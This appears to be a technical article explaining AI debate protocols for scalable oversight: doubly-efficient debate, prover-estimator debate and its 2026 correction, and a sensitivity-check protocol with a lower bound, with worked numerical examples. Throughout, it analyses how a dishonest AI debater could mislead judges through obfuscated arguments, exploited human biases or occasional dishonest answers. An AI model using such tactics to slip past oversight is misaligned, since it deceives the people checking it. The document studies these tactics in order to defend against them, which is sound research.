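The Lipschitz constant, K, measures this. A program is K-Lipschitz if changing the probability of each answer people give by at most δ changes the probability that the program's final answer is yes by at most Kδ, whatever the input.

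Suppose 1,000 people each give a yes-or-no answer, and each person would always answer the same way. These three programs use their answers:

| Program | Effect of an error of 0.1 percentage points in every answer | K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pick one person at random and report their answer | The result shifts by at most 0.1 points | 1 |
| Report whether the number of yeses is odd | The result is wrong 43% of the time | 1,000 |
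| Report whether all 1,000 said yes, when they all did | The result is wrong 63% of the time | 1,000 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the first two kinds of program to justify the condition. Any poll has small errors, and asking for a result that these errors can overturn is almost meaningless. No program of T steps can have a K much larger than T.

The third program is like a long chain of reasoning in which every step must be right. Such arguments are common, but the theorem for uncertain answers doesn't help with them, because the number of people the judge must ask grows with K². The pointing protocol still works if people always agree about each step.

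Theorem 6.2 covers K-Lipschitz programs with uncertain human answers. An honest debater wins at least 3/5 of the time against any opponent. Repeating the debate about 130 times and taking the majority verdict reduces the chance of a wrong verdict to below 1%. All three theorems allow a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. They compare as follows, leaving out constant factors.

| Theorem | Judge's time | Queries to people | Honest debater's time | Problems covered |
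| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.1 | S log T | constant | T log T | T steps with S symbols of memory, fixed human answers |
| 5.3 | l log T | constant | T log T | T steps, fixed human answers |
| 6.2 | K² + l log T | K² | K² T log T | T steps, uncertain human answers, K-Lipschitz |

The third theorem saves human effort only if K is much smaller than the square root of T. For a program that asks people a million questions, K must be well below 1,000.

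### How large the constant is

"Constant" means only that the number of queries doesn't grow with the length of the computation. The protocol sets d = 150K and has the judge collect r = 192 d² ln 100 answers, which is about 20 million for K = 1 and about two billion for K = 10.

The poll is this large because it has to detect tiny lies. With 20 million answers, the measured share is within 1/1,200 of the true share at least 98% of the time. Bob wins the challenge if the measured share differs from Alice's probability by 1/600 or more. The soundness proof considers three cases, which look like this when K = 1:

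| Alice's error | What an honest Bob does | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.25 percentage points | Almost never stops | All her errors together shift the final probability by less than 1/150 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 points | May or may not stop | If he stops, he wins at least 98% of the time. If he doesn't, the error is still too small to matter |
| 0.5 points or more | Almost always stops | He wins at least 98% of the time |

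A dishonest Alice wins with probability at most 1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50 = 2/5. The 1/3 is the chance that the program itself gives the wrong answer. The 1/150 accounts for small lies, the 1/25 for a big lie that escapes a challenge, and the 1/50 for Bob stopping when he shouldn't.

The proof would still work with a smaller poll. We could allow small lies to shift the result by up to 1/30 instead of 1/150, and bound polling errors more tightly with Hoeffding's inequality. The poll would then need about 133,000 answers, and a dishonest Alice's best chance would rise only from 40% to about 43%.

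Even that is far more than most tasks would need without a debate. The judge could run the program once with real people, asking each question once, and get the right answer at least two-thirds of the time, so a task with 300 questions would take 300 answers. When human answers are uncertain, the published protocol therefore saves human effort only on computations that need human answers to more than about 20 million questions, or about 133,000 with the smaller poll.

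The honest debaters also have a lot to do. To state an accurate probability, an honest Alice predicts an answer 192 d² log(100T) times at each step. For K = 1 and a program of 1,000 steps, that is about 50 million predictions per step. A language model might state a probability directly, but it would have to be within about a tenth of a percentage point of the share of people who would say yes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may overestimate how well AI systems can predict people, and leave open whether approximate predictions would be enough.

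### The computer-checked proof

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also formalised Theorem 6.2 in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Irving (2023) called it "a fairly simple theorem" in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* and described the paper as a baby step. The main purpose of the formalisation was to learn Lean.

The constants in the Lean proof differ from those in the paper, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise trusting the Lean ones when in doubt. The 20 million above comes from the paper's protocol, so anyone planning a real poll should check the Lean code first.

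The Lean version also takes its random numbers from outside the debate, so the computer hasn't checked the step where Alice and Bob produce them together. A developer who runs both debaters could supply the numbers. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the notes that accompany the code, the proof covers correctness and counts only oracle queries as time. The proof also defines K slightly differently, which makes the theorem a little stronger.

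### A study of studies

Under this protocol, the researcher's plan for the meta-analysis on caffeine and learning would be the program. Alice would carry out the plan and write down everything needed to show that she followed it, such as the passages that justify including each study. Bob would check each step.

Suppose Alice reaches a study she thinks has a clear methodological flaw, and says 3/4 of people would agree. If Bob accepts this, the random draw leaves the study out with probability 3/4. If he stops the debate, the judge sends the question to human raters. With K = 1, Alice wins if between about 74.8% and 75.2% of them see a flaw. If 74% do, she loses, even though most raters agreed with her.

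So the debate is about how many people would see a flaw, and the conclusion of the meta-analysis is also a probability. The number of answers the poll needs depends on how the conclusion uses the studies. If the conclusion rests on an average that each study affects only slightly, K can be small. If it holds only when 200 judgements all go the same way, K can be as high as 200, in which case the poll would need 40,000 times as many answers as it would for K = 1.

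### Solutions that the AI proposes

The researcher may have no plan and just ask whether caffeine improves learning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the theorems to this case. Alice first writes down a proposed solution, here a plan with a step-by-step justification. The debate is then about a program that checks whether each step of the plan is clearly justified and then carries the plan out. Bob can object to any step of the justification or of the work.

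This covers the problems in NP and MA when the judge can ask people questions as part of the check. It requires about the same resources as before. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider these problems arguably the most important for safety, because they include the case where an AI proposes a plan and argues at length that it will have the intended effect.

The theorems assume that an honest Alice already has the solution, and they count only the time she spends defending it. They don't cover how she finds it. If a solution exists but she hasn't found it, she loses, so a verdict against her means only that her solution fails, not that there is no solution.

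### Only arguments that people could have checked

The main limit of these theorems is that Alice has to write out the whole argument in steps that careful people with enough time could check, even though the judge looks at only one step.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues relate their protocols to process-based feedback, training methods that supervise an AI's reasoning as well as its final answer. Under these protocols, a model can't win honestly if it reaches the right answer through reasoning it can't write down.

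For example, suppose a model has learned to spot a rare disease from a million labelled scans. It is usually right about new scans, but it can't explain its diagnoses in terms a doctor could check. One way to justify a diagnosis would be to compare the new scan with each of the million, which takes a million steps. The protocol could handle that, though the debaters would have to write and read a million-step transcript for every patient. If the evidence lies in how pairs of old scans differ, there are about 500 billion pairs, and the debate would be too long to be practical. The theorem still applies in both cases, because both step counts are polynomial in the number of scans.

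If Alice could use her learned shortcuts as single steps, the transcript would be short again, but obfuscated arguments would return. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether a model in between could always give the honest debater an efficient strategy without anyone having to write out the whole argument.

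## Prover-estimator debate

Bob loses to obfuscated arguments because he has to say which sub-claim is false, so prover-estimator debate requires him only to estimate how likely each sub-claim is to be true. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed the protocol in June 2025. In July 2026 they published a corrected version with Chen, Li and Xun, because the original's main theorem relied on a faulty definition of stability, which measures how far small errors in sub-claims can shift the main claim. The theorems below are from the corrected version.

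### How a debate runs

Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. A debate has six steps:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the right answer is yes. The judge draws yes or no at random with Bob's probability, and Alice earns a small reward if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the claim into sub-claims.
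3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims. They can depend on one another, so he can say that the second is 99% likely if the first is true and 10% likely if it isn't.
4. The judge works out what Bob's new probabilities imply about the current claim. If this differs from his earlier number in the direction Alice predicted, she gains the difference times the stake for that round. If it differs in the other direction, she loses that much.
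5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it.
6. After d rounds, people judge the last sub-claim. Their verdict counts as 1 for true and 0 for false, and Alice gains or loses the difference between it and Bob's probability, again depending on the direction she predicted.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stake is 1 at the last step and is divided by ρ for each step before that, so the stake in step 1 is only 1/ρᵈ⁺¹.

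In earlier forms of debate, Bob attacks the argument and chooses which sub-claim to examine next. In prover-estimator debate, Alice makes both the argument and that choice, and Bob never argues against anything. A copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence for the last sub-claim, so she can't adapt her evidence to how the debate went.

### What an honest Alice can count on

Suppose Alice says, correctly, that a bridge can carry 40-tonne lorries. She offers four pieces of evidence: the design calculations, a load test, sensor readings and the record of an identical bridge. The judge accepts the claim if at least three hold up, and in fact all four do. With ρ = 2 and one round, the stakes are 1/4, 1/2 and 1. The table gives Alice's average rewards when Bob is honest and when he understates the main claim.

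| Bob's probability for the claim | His probability for each piece of evidence | Step 1 | Consistency check | People's verdict | Alice's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 100% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 95% | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

In the last row, Bob stays consistent by linking his doubts. He says there is a 10% chance that the calculations and the load test both fail, and a separate 10% chance that the sensors and the identical bridge's record both fail. Each piece then has a 90% chance of holding up, and the claim has an 80% chance. However he spreads the lie, he loses 0.05. If all the stakes were 1, Alice would get 0.90 in the last row and 1.00 against an honest Bob, so Bob would gain by lying. The stakes have to grow because a lie can shrink as the debate moves down to the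 sub-claims.

The number ρ measures how much it can shrink. A split is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most e, the combined answer is wrong with probability at most ρe, however the errors are correlated. Complexity theorists had already studied the same quantity as fractional block sensitivity. For the bridge, ρ is 2. If one of the four pieces of evidence were false, the claim would still stand, but ρ would be 3, because an error in any of the other three would overturn it. If the judge required all four pieces to hold and they did, ρ would be 4.

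### The correction

The June 2025 definition limited the error in each of Bob's probabilities given the answers before it, and required ρ to be below 1. For the bridge, if each of these errors is at most 1%, the chance that two or more pieces of evidence fail is at most about 0.06%. The argument therefore seemed to shrink errors as they passed upwards.

Bob's linked doubts don't fit this definition. Suppose he says there is a 1% chance that the calculations fail, and that if they fail, the load test is certain to fail too. The second statement is badly wrong, but it applies only in the 1% of cases where the calculations fail, so his overall probability for the load test is still 99%. By linking the other two pieces in the same way, he can assign 2% doubt to the main claim and only 1% to each piece.

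The corrected definition uses the overall probability of each sub-claim and allows the errors to depend on each other in any way. With this definition, ρ is at least 1 whenever the sub-claims matter at all. In the corrected proof, the stakes grow by exactly ρ, which cancels the shrinking.

### Why Alice gains nothing from a flaw she can't find

Suppose the claim is that a number is prime, when it is actually the product of two secret primes, and the search for a factor is split into ten intervals. Bob runs the fast primality test and gives the claim a probability of 0%. He doesn't know which interval contains the factor, so he says that exactly one does and that each interval is 90% likely to be empty. These probabilities are consistent, so Alice earns nothing from the check.

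Alice then picks an interval and says 90% is too low. If she can't find the factor either, she is right nine times out of ten and gains 0.1 each time. The tenth time she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. The same holds if she splits the interval again, because Bob says each part is 99% likely to be empty. Bob's ignorance no longer hurts him, because he can state it as an accurate probability.

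This is like betting against a weather forecaster. If the forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on some days and you can't tell which of those days will be wet, you can't make money betting at those odds, even if someone with a better model could.

The proof makes this precise. Suppose a test is any small calculation that can call on Alice's abilities, look at a set of answers and Bob's probabilities, and return a score between −1 and 1. Bob's probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth, to within δ, if every such test satisfies

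|average score on the true answers − average score on answers drawn from Bob's probabilities| < δ.

Alice's choices of a direction and a sub-claim to pursue amount to tests of this kind. If no such test can distinguish Bob's probabilities from the truth, her expected gain from each check is close to zero.

To show that Bob can always produce such probabilities, the proof builds them as follows:

1. For every claim, start by giving each possible combination of answers to the sub-claims the same probability.
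2. Look for a test that Alice could use to tell these probabilities from the truth.
3. If there is one, shift the probabilities a little in the direction that makes the test less useful.
4. Repeat until no test has an advantage of δ or more.

This procedure is online gradient descent, a standard method for correcting a guess as each new objection arrives. A known theorem limits how many corrections it needs, and the limit depends on δ and the number of sub-claims but not on how hard the sub-claims are to settle. Bob's finished strategy consists of these corrections, so it is only moderately larger than Alice's, at least in theory.

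Nobody could run this procedure, though, because steps 2 and 3 use the true answers, which can take exponential time to compute. The proof shows that Bob has a good strategy and bounds its size, but gives no practical way to find it. The UK government's AI Security Institute says in *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of its research agenda, that the exponential time is probably unavoidable. It asks for a proof or a counterexample, and for natural assumptions under which a polynomial-time version would exist.

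### The two theorems

L(x) is the right answer to question x, A(x) is Alice's answer, and V(x) is her total reward. Questions come from some distribution, such as the training set. Alice's argument is provable if she can correctly answer every sub-claim that could come up in it.

Theorem 6.1 has two parts:

- **Completeness.** Suppose a randomly chosen question has a provable argument with probability at least 1 − γ, and a ρ-stable one with probability at least 1 − γ. Then Alice has a strategy that earns her an average of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on at least a 1 − 2γ share of questions, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.
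- **Soundness.** For every strategy of Alice's and every η > 0, Bob has a reply that keeps her average reward over all questions to at most P[A(x) = L(x)]/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η.

The soundness part does not require stability or provability. It bounds the size of Bob's strategy by a constant times w · 2³ʷ · n · d²/η², where w is the number of sub-claims in each split, d is the number of rounds and n is the length of the question. Each step of Bob's strategy may call Alice's strategy.

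Theorem 6.2 turns this into a statement about training. In a Stackelberg equilibrium led by Alice, she commits to a strategy first, Bob plays his best reply, and she has chosen the strategy that does best against such replies. Suppose her arguments are provable and stable with probability at least 1 − ε each, and η = ε/ρᵈ⁺¹. Then in every equilibrium of this kind,

P[A(x) = L(x)] > 1 − 5ε.

This also holds if the equilibrium is only approximate, as long as Alice can't gain more than ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ by switching strategies.

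Take d = 5, ρ = 2 and ε = 0.02, so that ρᵈ⁺¹ = 64. The proof shows that Alice's answers are right more than 90% of the time by comparing two rewards. An honest Alice can earn at least 0.96/64, or 0.0150. If she answers 10% of questions wrongly, a good Bob limits her to 0.9/64 + 0.02/64, or about 0.0144. Honesty therefore earns her only about 0.0006 more, in a game where the last step alone can gain or lose her a whole point.

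The guarantee also holds only on average, so a debater at this equilibrium could still answer a small fraction of questions dishonestly, as Li and colleagues point out. Their own protocol aims for a stronger equilibrium that holds for each question.

### What an honest Bob has to compute

For four sub-claims per split, the bound on Bob's strategy in this example works out like this:

- η = 0.02/64 = 1/3,200, so 1/η² is 10,240,000.
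- w · 2³ʷ · d² = 4 × 4,096 × 25 = 409,600.
- The product is about 4 × 10¹², which we then multiply by the length of the question and by a constant that the theorem doesn't give.

The tree of sub-claims has only 4⁵ = 1,024 claims at the bottom, so Bob would do far better to check every one. Making the tree deeper doesn't help with these settings. The bound grows in proportion to d²ρ²ᵈ and the tree in proportion to wᵈ, so the bound can fall below the size of the tree only if w is larger than ρ². With nine sub-claims per split and ρ = 2, and ignoring the hidden constant, the bound falls below the size of the tree at about 47 levels, when the tree has more than 10⁴⁴ bottom-level claims.

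This is an upper bound, and a trained Bob might need much less. UK AISI asks whether anyone can remove one of its factors or show that the bound is tight. Until someone does, we can conclude very little from the theorem about debates of a realistic size.

The protocol does give a stronger training signal. If Bob picked sub-claims at random in the original debate game, he would find a single hidden flaw in this tree once in 1,024 debates. In prover-estimator debate, Alice loses about 1/64 of a point on average when she answers wrongly.

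| | Honest Alice, dishonest Bob | Honest Bob, dishonest Alice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge's cost | d consistency checks and one human judgement | the same |
| Honest AI's cost | answering every sub-claim she makes | at most about w · 2³ʷ · n · d²/η² steps, each of which may call Alice |
| Dishonest AI's power | unlimited | no abilities that Bob can't call on |
| Problems covered | those with provable, ρ-stable arguments | all, on average over questions |

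A commenter on the Alignment Forum asked what happens if a dishonest Alice knows where the flaw in her argument is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theorem assumes both can use the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to steer the debate in ways Bob can't defend against. Irving thought it would help to let Bob see Alice's thoughts or the context she works from.

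### What stability excludes

Suppose Alice has a correct proof with ten steps, all of which must hold. A dishonest Bob gives her conclusion a probability of 0% and says that exactly one step is wrong, so each is 90% likely to be right. An honest Bob gives the same numbers in the factoring example. Alice gets nothing at step 1, nothing from the consistency check and 0.10 from people's verdict. She would have got 0.25 against an honest Bob. If each step splits into ten more, and each of those into ten again, she gets 0.001 instead of the 0.0625 that a 2-stable argument would guarantee.

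Setting ρ to 10 would allow for such proofs, but then an honest Alice is guaranteed only 1/10ᵈ⁺¹, which is less than Bob's chance of finding a flaw by picking steps at random. So the protocol is of little use for delicate arguments, even correct ones.

In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) describe stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. If no stable argument exists, an honest Alice may earn very little, but a dishonest one still can't earn much. They compare an obfuscated argument to code that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The code is probably full of bugs, but neither the reviewer nor the programmer can find them. The protocol gives the programmer almost no reward for such code.

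The soundness result also lets developers use Alice's average reward as a warning sign. With d = 5, ρ = 2 and η = 1/3,200, an average reward of 0.0145 would imply that Alice is right about 91% of the time. If her average stays well below 0.0145, they can't rely on her answers. A high reward implies accuracy only if Bob plays nearly as well as the theorem assumes, since a weak Bob would let a dishonest Alice collect the same reward.

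"Safe" has a narrow meaning here. UK AISI notes that the theorems guarantee nothing when a problem has no perfect answer, and the debate "could output anything". A dishonest Alice earns little in that case, but an honest one may too, so training does not clearly favor honesty. The institute would like a definition of honesty weaker than correctness, so that a debate at least returns the model's real best guess.

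### Where stable arguments might come from

The June 2025 version proved, under the old definition, that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support each human judgement in the original argument. The construction is to ask about each piece of evidence and take the majority answer, a method von Neumann used to build reliable machines out of unreliable parts.

The new argument reaches the same conclusion as the old one only if its evidence is independent. If the bridge's design calculations and the record of the identical bridge rely on the same wrong figure for the strength of the steel, both may be wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras warned that no number of questions to the human-judgement oracle can establish independence. Someone has to know how the evidence came about. The need for independence weakens the claim that stability matters only for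 usefulness, because a debate can correctly settle the stable version of an argument and still give the wrong answer to the original question.

UK AISI also expects most real arguments to have at least one unstable point. For example, an AI may first have to spell out what a vague question means, and if it gets that wrong, the evidence that follows is irrelevant. The theorems assume such steps are known to everyone, which the institute considers unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. It suspects that accidental mistakes at these points do less damage than deliberate ones, and asks whether a weaker form of stability would prevent the deliberate ones.

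### Does it solve the obfuscated arguments problem?

Barnes, who had helped identify the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, praised the technical work in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. But she didn't think it should be "a substantial update" on whether such arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading. Irving agreed with her comment, and the post says that the paper doesn't resolve whether most questions have stable arguments in practice.

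Jacob Pfau, another commenter, asked why the paper shouldn't be a big update. He thought many people had believed that obfuscation let dishonest debaters win, and the paper shows that a protocol can stop them. Barnes answered that she had always seen obfuscation as a completeness problem, because the hard part is accepting honest arguments that look obfuscated. She didn't think the protocol solved the examples in the 2020 post.

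The ten-step proof supports Barnes on this point, because Bob can dismiss it with the same numbers he uses against an obfuscated argument. The protocol still improves on ignoring every suspicious argument, since it rewards honest arguments that are stable and whose sub-claims Alice can answer.

Barnes sees two ways in which the problem might still turn out to be manageable:

- Obfuscated arguments may rarely matter in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because a debater who knows something can usually give a short, stable argument for it. She suggested that the honest debaters in her own experiments could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. But she also thought it was easy to find exceptions, such as a model that has learned to translate a language without any example translations.
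- A better protocol might detect whether the debaters could easily tell which part of an argument was flawed. This would let in long, delicate arguments that the debaters do understand, such as a proof that a fast test for primes works.

Barnes also argued that an argument's length trades off against its stability. The important quantity is how quickly the judge gets evidence about which debater is lying. Irving added that Alice must be able to answer her own sub-claims. Otherwise, one could rewrite almost any problem as polynomials, which would supply plenty of independent evidence in the form of questions Alice can't answer.

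Experiments are needed to test whether people can find stable arguments. Irving said that experiments since 2020 had been underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments, and that he wanted to build datasets to look for them. Pfau proposed debates about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with only the debaters able to see the proof. A dishonest debater could describe a different correct proof. The honest debater would then have to argue about which proof is more natural, and it is unclear what independent evidence for that would look like. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage deeply with each question, and thought that experiments should aim for very reliable verdicts rather than a statistically significant improvement over a baseline.

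Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, asked what happens if people always judge upbeat claims to be true and gloomy ones to be false. Alice writes the sub-claims, so she can word them to suit this bias. If Bob gives honest probabilities, he loses when people judge the last claim. If he predicts people's verdicts instead, his probabilities may be inconsistent from one round to the next. Irving agreed that this was a big issue, but said it isn't specific to debate, because biased answers could also spoil a computation that checked every branch. UK AISI asks whether Bob could have a way to block questions that exploit such biases.

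UK AISI would also like a protocol that allows counterarguments again. In the 2018 game, Bob could win by pointing out something that Alice had left out, whereas in prover-estimator debate he can only lower his probability and wait for her to choose which part of the argument to examine.

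## Debate with a check on sensitivity, and a limit on all such protocols

In October 2026, four of the six people who wrote the corrected version of prover-estimator debate published a protocol that covers the same problems and again lets Bob choose the sub-claim. In Li and colleagues' protocol, each time Alice splits a claim, Bob can either show that the split is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses, or draw one sub-claim at random and continue the debate there. He never has to know which sub-claim is false. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind that treats human judgement as a black box can work with much less checking.

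The running example is the AI agent that does social science research. Suppose its paper relies on a statistical assumption, and everyone agrees to accept the assumption if most of 99 published papers support it. Each sub-claim is that one paper is correct and supports the assumption. Alice says that 66 of them do. If she is wrong about the assumption, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 sub-claims are false. Bob can then pick one of the 66 at random and, without knowing anything about the papers, have at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26%) of finding a false one.

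If Alice says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, one false sub-claim is enough to overturn the majority, and Bob may have only a 2% chance of finding it.

### Fractional block sensitivity

Fractional block sensitivity measures this difference for any rule that combines yes-or-no answers. A set of sub-claims is a sensitive block if changing Alice's answers to exactly those sub-claims would change the combined answer. In the bridge example, at least three of the four pieces of evidence must hold, and Alice says that all four do, so any set of two or more pieces is a sensitive block.

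Now give each sensitive block B a weight v_B of zero or more. For each sub-claim, the blocks that contain it may weigh at most 1 in total. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that this limit allows:

maximise Σ v_B, with Σ v_B ≤ 1 over the blocks B that contain i, for every sub-claim i.

For the bridge, we can give weight 1 to each of two blocks, for a total of 2: the calculations with the load test, and the sensors with the identical bridge's record. A dishonest Bob linked his doubts in these same two pairs in prover-estimator debate.

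This is a linear program, meaning a problem of maximising or minimising a sum under limits that are also sums. Every linear program has a partner, its dual. Here the dual puts a weight t_i of zero or more on each sub-claim, so that every sensitive block weighs at least 1:

minimise Σ t_i, with Σ t_i ≥ 1 over the sub-claims i in B, for every sensitive block B.

For the bridge, a weight of 1/2 on each piece of evidence works, and the total is again 2. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first program as packing weight onto the blocks and the second as hitting every block. The first total can never exceed the second:

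Σ_B v_B ≤ Σ_B v_B · (Σ_{i in B} t_i) = Σ_i t_i · (Σ_{B containing i} v_B) ≤ Σ_i t_i.

The two programs' best totals are always equal, by a standard theorem. So if we find a solution to each program and the totals match, as they do for the bridge, both solutions are optimal.

For the 99 papers, the best dual weights are 1/17 for each of the 66 papers that Alice counts and 0 for the rest. Every sensitive block contains at least 17 of these 66 papers, so its total weight is at least 1. The weights add up to 66/17, or about 3.9. Spreading weight evenly over all sets of 17 of the 66 papers gives the same total in the first program.

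The measure depends on Alice's answers as well as the rule:

| Rule | Alice's answers | Fewest false answers if she is lying | ρ | Bob's chance of picking a false one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most of 99 must hold | 99 yes | 50 | 1.98 | 51% |
| Most of 99 must hold | 66 yes, 33 no | 17 | 3.9 | 26% |
| Most of 99 must hold | 50 yes, 49 no | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| All 99 must hold | 99 yes | 1 | 99 | 1% |
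| All 99 must hold | 98 yes, 1 no | 1 | 1 | 100% |

If all w parts of an argument must hold and Alice says they all do, then ρ = w. In the last row, Alice says the conclusion fails and points to the part that makes it fail, so Bob knows where to look.

### The protocol

The debate has a limit ρ on sensitivity and a number of rounds d, both fixed in advance.

1. Alice answers the main question yes or no.
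2. She splits the current claim into sub-claims and answers each one. If the agreed rule doesn't turn these answers into her answer for the current claim, she loses.
3. Bob solves the dual program. If the total weight is more than ρ, Alice loses.
4. Otherwise Bob draws a sub-claim, choosing each with probability t_i divided by the total weight. Alice must now defend her answer to it, and steps 2 to 4 repeat.
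5. After d rounds, people judge the last sub-claim. Alice wins if their verdict matches her answer.

An honest Alice always wins if she can answer every sub-claim and find a split within the limit at each level, because her answer is true whichever sub-claim Bob picks.

If Alice's answer to the main question is wrong, she loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. Take any round in which her answer to the current claim is wrong and she has passed both checks, and let B be the set of sub-claims she has answered wrongly. The agreed rule turns right answers into a right conclusion, so correcting every answer in B would change her conclusion, which makes B a sensitive block. The dual weights in B add up to at least 1, and all the weights together add up to at most ρ, so Bob picks a sub-claim from B with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice then has to defend another wrong answer. After d rounds, the chance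 that people are looking at a wrong answer is at least 1/ρᵈ.

Suppose each of the 99 sub-claims splits into 99 parts in the same way, with a 66 to 33 vote, and each of those parts does too. That makes 970,299 claims at the bottom. One run of the debate catches a lie with probability (17/66)³, or about 1.7%, so 174 runs catch it with 95% probability. With five levels there are 9.5 billion claims at the bottom, and about 2,640 runs are enough to reach the same 95%.

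If Bob drew from all 99 papers with equal odds instead of using the dual weights, his chance in each round would fall from 26% to 17%. Over three levels, he would need more than three times as many runs.

The dual program is easy to solve for a majority vote because all the "yes" answers are interchangeable. An arbitrary rule with w parts can have almost 2ʷ sensitive blocks, and each adds a condition to the program, so in general either the splits must be small or the rules must be simple.

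### What the proof takes for granted

The step that shows B isn't empty depends on the agreed rule being right. Alice could choose 99 papers that favour her and leave out 300 that don't. All her sub-claims would then be true and Bob would find nothing, yet the assumption could still be unjustified. Li and colleagues require, by definition, that the rule reject any split whose true answers wouldn't settle the claim, and that people can easily check that it does. So someone has to judge whether each split is fair, and the sensitivity check doesn't cover that judgement.

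The proof also assumes that people judge the last sub-claim correctly. An honest Alice has to win all 174 runs, and if people misjudge 1% of the final claims at random, she does so only 17% of the time. Counting her losses instead of requiring her to win every run would help, since she would lose about 1% of runs when honest and 2.7% when lying, but telling these rates apart reliably would take several hundred runs. An argument with a larger ρᵈ needs even more accurate verdicts, because a lie then shows up in a smaller share of runs.

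### Dominant strategies and Stackelberg equilibria

The guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds at a Stackelberg equilibrium, where Alice commits first, because the proof can build Bob's strategy only once hers is fixed. If training changes Alice's strategy, Bob's old one may no longer work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she trains against an opponent who has adapted to her current strategy.

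In the new protocol, Bob follows the same instructions whatever Alice does. He solves a linear program and draws a random number, so an ordinary computer program could play his part. Alice gains nothing from being much more capable than Bob, whereas in prover-estimator debate she might.

Li and colleagues say that honesty is a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. This is true for an honest Alice within the sensitivity limit, since she always wins, and nearly true for Bob. If Bob knew where Alice's lie was, he would do better to go straight to it than to draw at random. But with enough runs, drawing at random wins at least 95% of the time, so no other strategy could improve on it by more than five percentage points.

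The new protocol's guarantee also holds for each question separately, so Bob has the same chance of catching a wrong answer on any topic. If it held only on average, the few wrong answers could all be about the same drug or the same client.

Alice's guarantee holds only if she can find a split within the limit. Suppose that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption and the limit is ρ = 4. If Alice truthfully says so, she loses because her split is too sensitive. If she falsely says that only 33 support it, she has to lie about 17 papers, but her split passes the check because it now shows a large majority against the assumption. Bob catches her 26% of the time, so in a single run of one round she does better by lying. If they repeat the debate, she loses almost every time by lying but still loses every time by telling the truth, so the protocol gives her no reason to be honest on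 such questions.

The two protocols compare as follows, with w sub-claims per split and η as the error that prover-estimator debate allows in Alice's average reward.

| | Prover-estimator debate | Debate with a sensitivity check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who picks the next sub-claim | Alice | Bob, at random, using the dual weights |
| Judge's cost | d consistency checks and one human judgement per debate | d sensitivity checks and one human judgement per run, with about 3ρᵈ runs for 95% certainty |
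| Honest Alice's cost | answering every sub-claim she makes | the same, in every run |
| Honest Bob's cost | at most about w · 2³ʷ · n · d²/η² steps, each of which may call Alice | d linear programs per run |
| Dishonest AI's power | unlimited for Bob; for Alice, no abilities that Bob can't call on | unlimited for both |
| Problems covered | those with provable, ρ-stable arguments, on average over questions | the same, on each question |

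In the prover-estimator example with five levels and ρ = 2, the bound on Bob's work ran to trillions of steps, but the new protocol needs only 95 runs to catch a lie with 95% probability. The tree has 1,024 claims at the bottom, so this is the first time the guarantee takes less work than checking everything in a tree small enough to try.

### Why no black-box protocol can do much better

The obfuscated argument about factoring fails the sensitivity check. Alice says that all ten intervals are free of factors, so ρ is 10, which exceeds the limit of 4, and she loses. A correct proof with ten steps fails in the same way. A cleverer protocol might tell the two apart, but Li and colleagues show that there is a limit to how well any protocol can do this.

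Their theorem gives the judge a lot of help. The judge sees the whole tree of sub-claims, and Bob is honest and on the judge's side. Together they can ask Alice anything and choose each question to the human-judgement oracle after seeing the answers to earlier ones. The theorem treats them as a single checker and counts how many times either consults the oracle.

The three-level example with 99 papers shows how the proof works by comparing two worlds. In the first, Alice's claim is true and every vote in the tree is 66 to 33. In the second, people would answer differently about some of the claims at the bottom. These claims are chosen by picking 17 papers at random from the 66 on the winning side, then 17 from the winning side of each of those votes, and then 17 again. Changing the resulting 4,913 answers lowers the winning side from 66 votes to 49 at each affected point, which makes the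 main claim false.

Alice tells the same story in both worlds, so the checker can't tell them apart without asking about one of the 4,913 claims. Any particular claim at the bottom is among them with probability at most (17/66)³, or about 1 in 58.5, so a checker who makes m queries notices the difference with probability at most m/58.5.

The same reasoning works for any tree. If ρ is at least some value at every split, a checker who makes m queries is at most m/ρᵈ more likely to accept the true claim than some false one. A checker who is right with probability at least 1 − ε in both worlds therefore needs

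m ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ.

In the example, a checker who wants to be right 95% of the time needs at least 53 queries, and the protocol uses 174. The bound applies to each argument, so a protocol can't get below it by doing badly only on a few unusual ones. It does require all the questions at the bottom to be different, because if they were all the same, one query would settle them.

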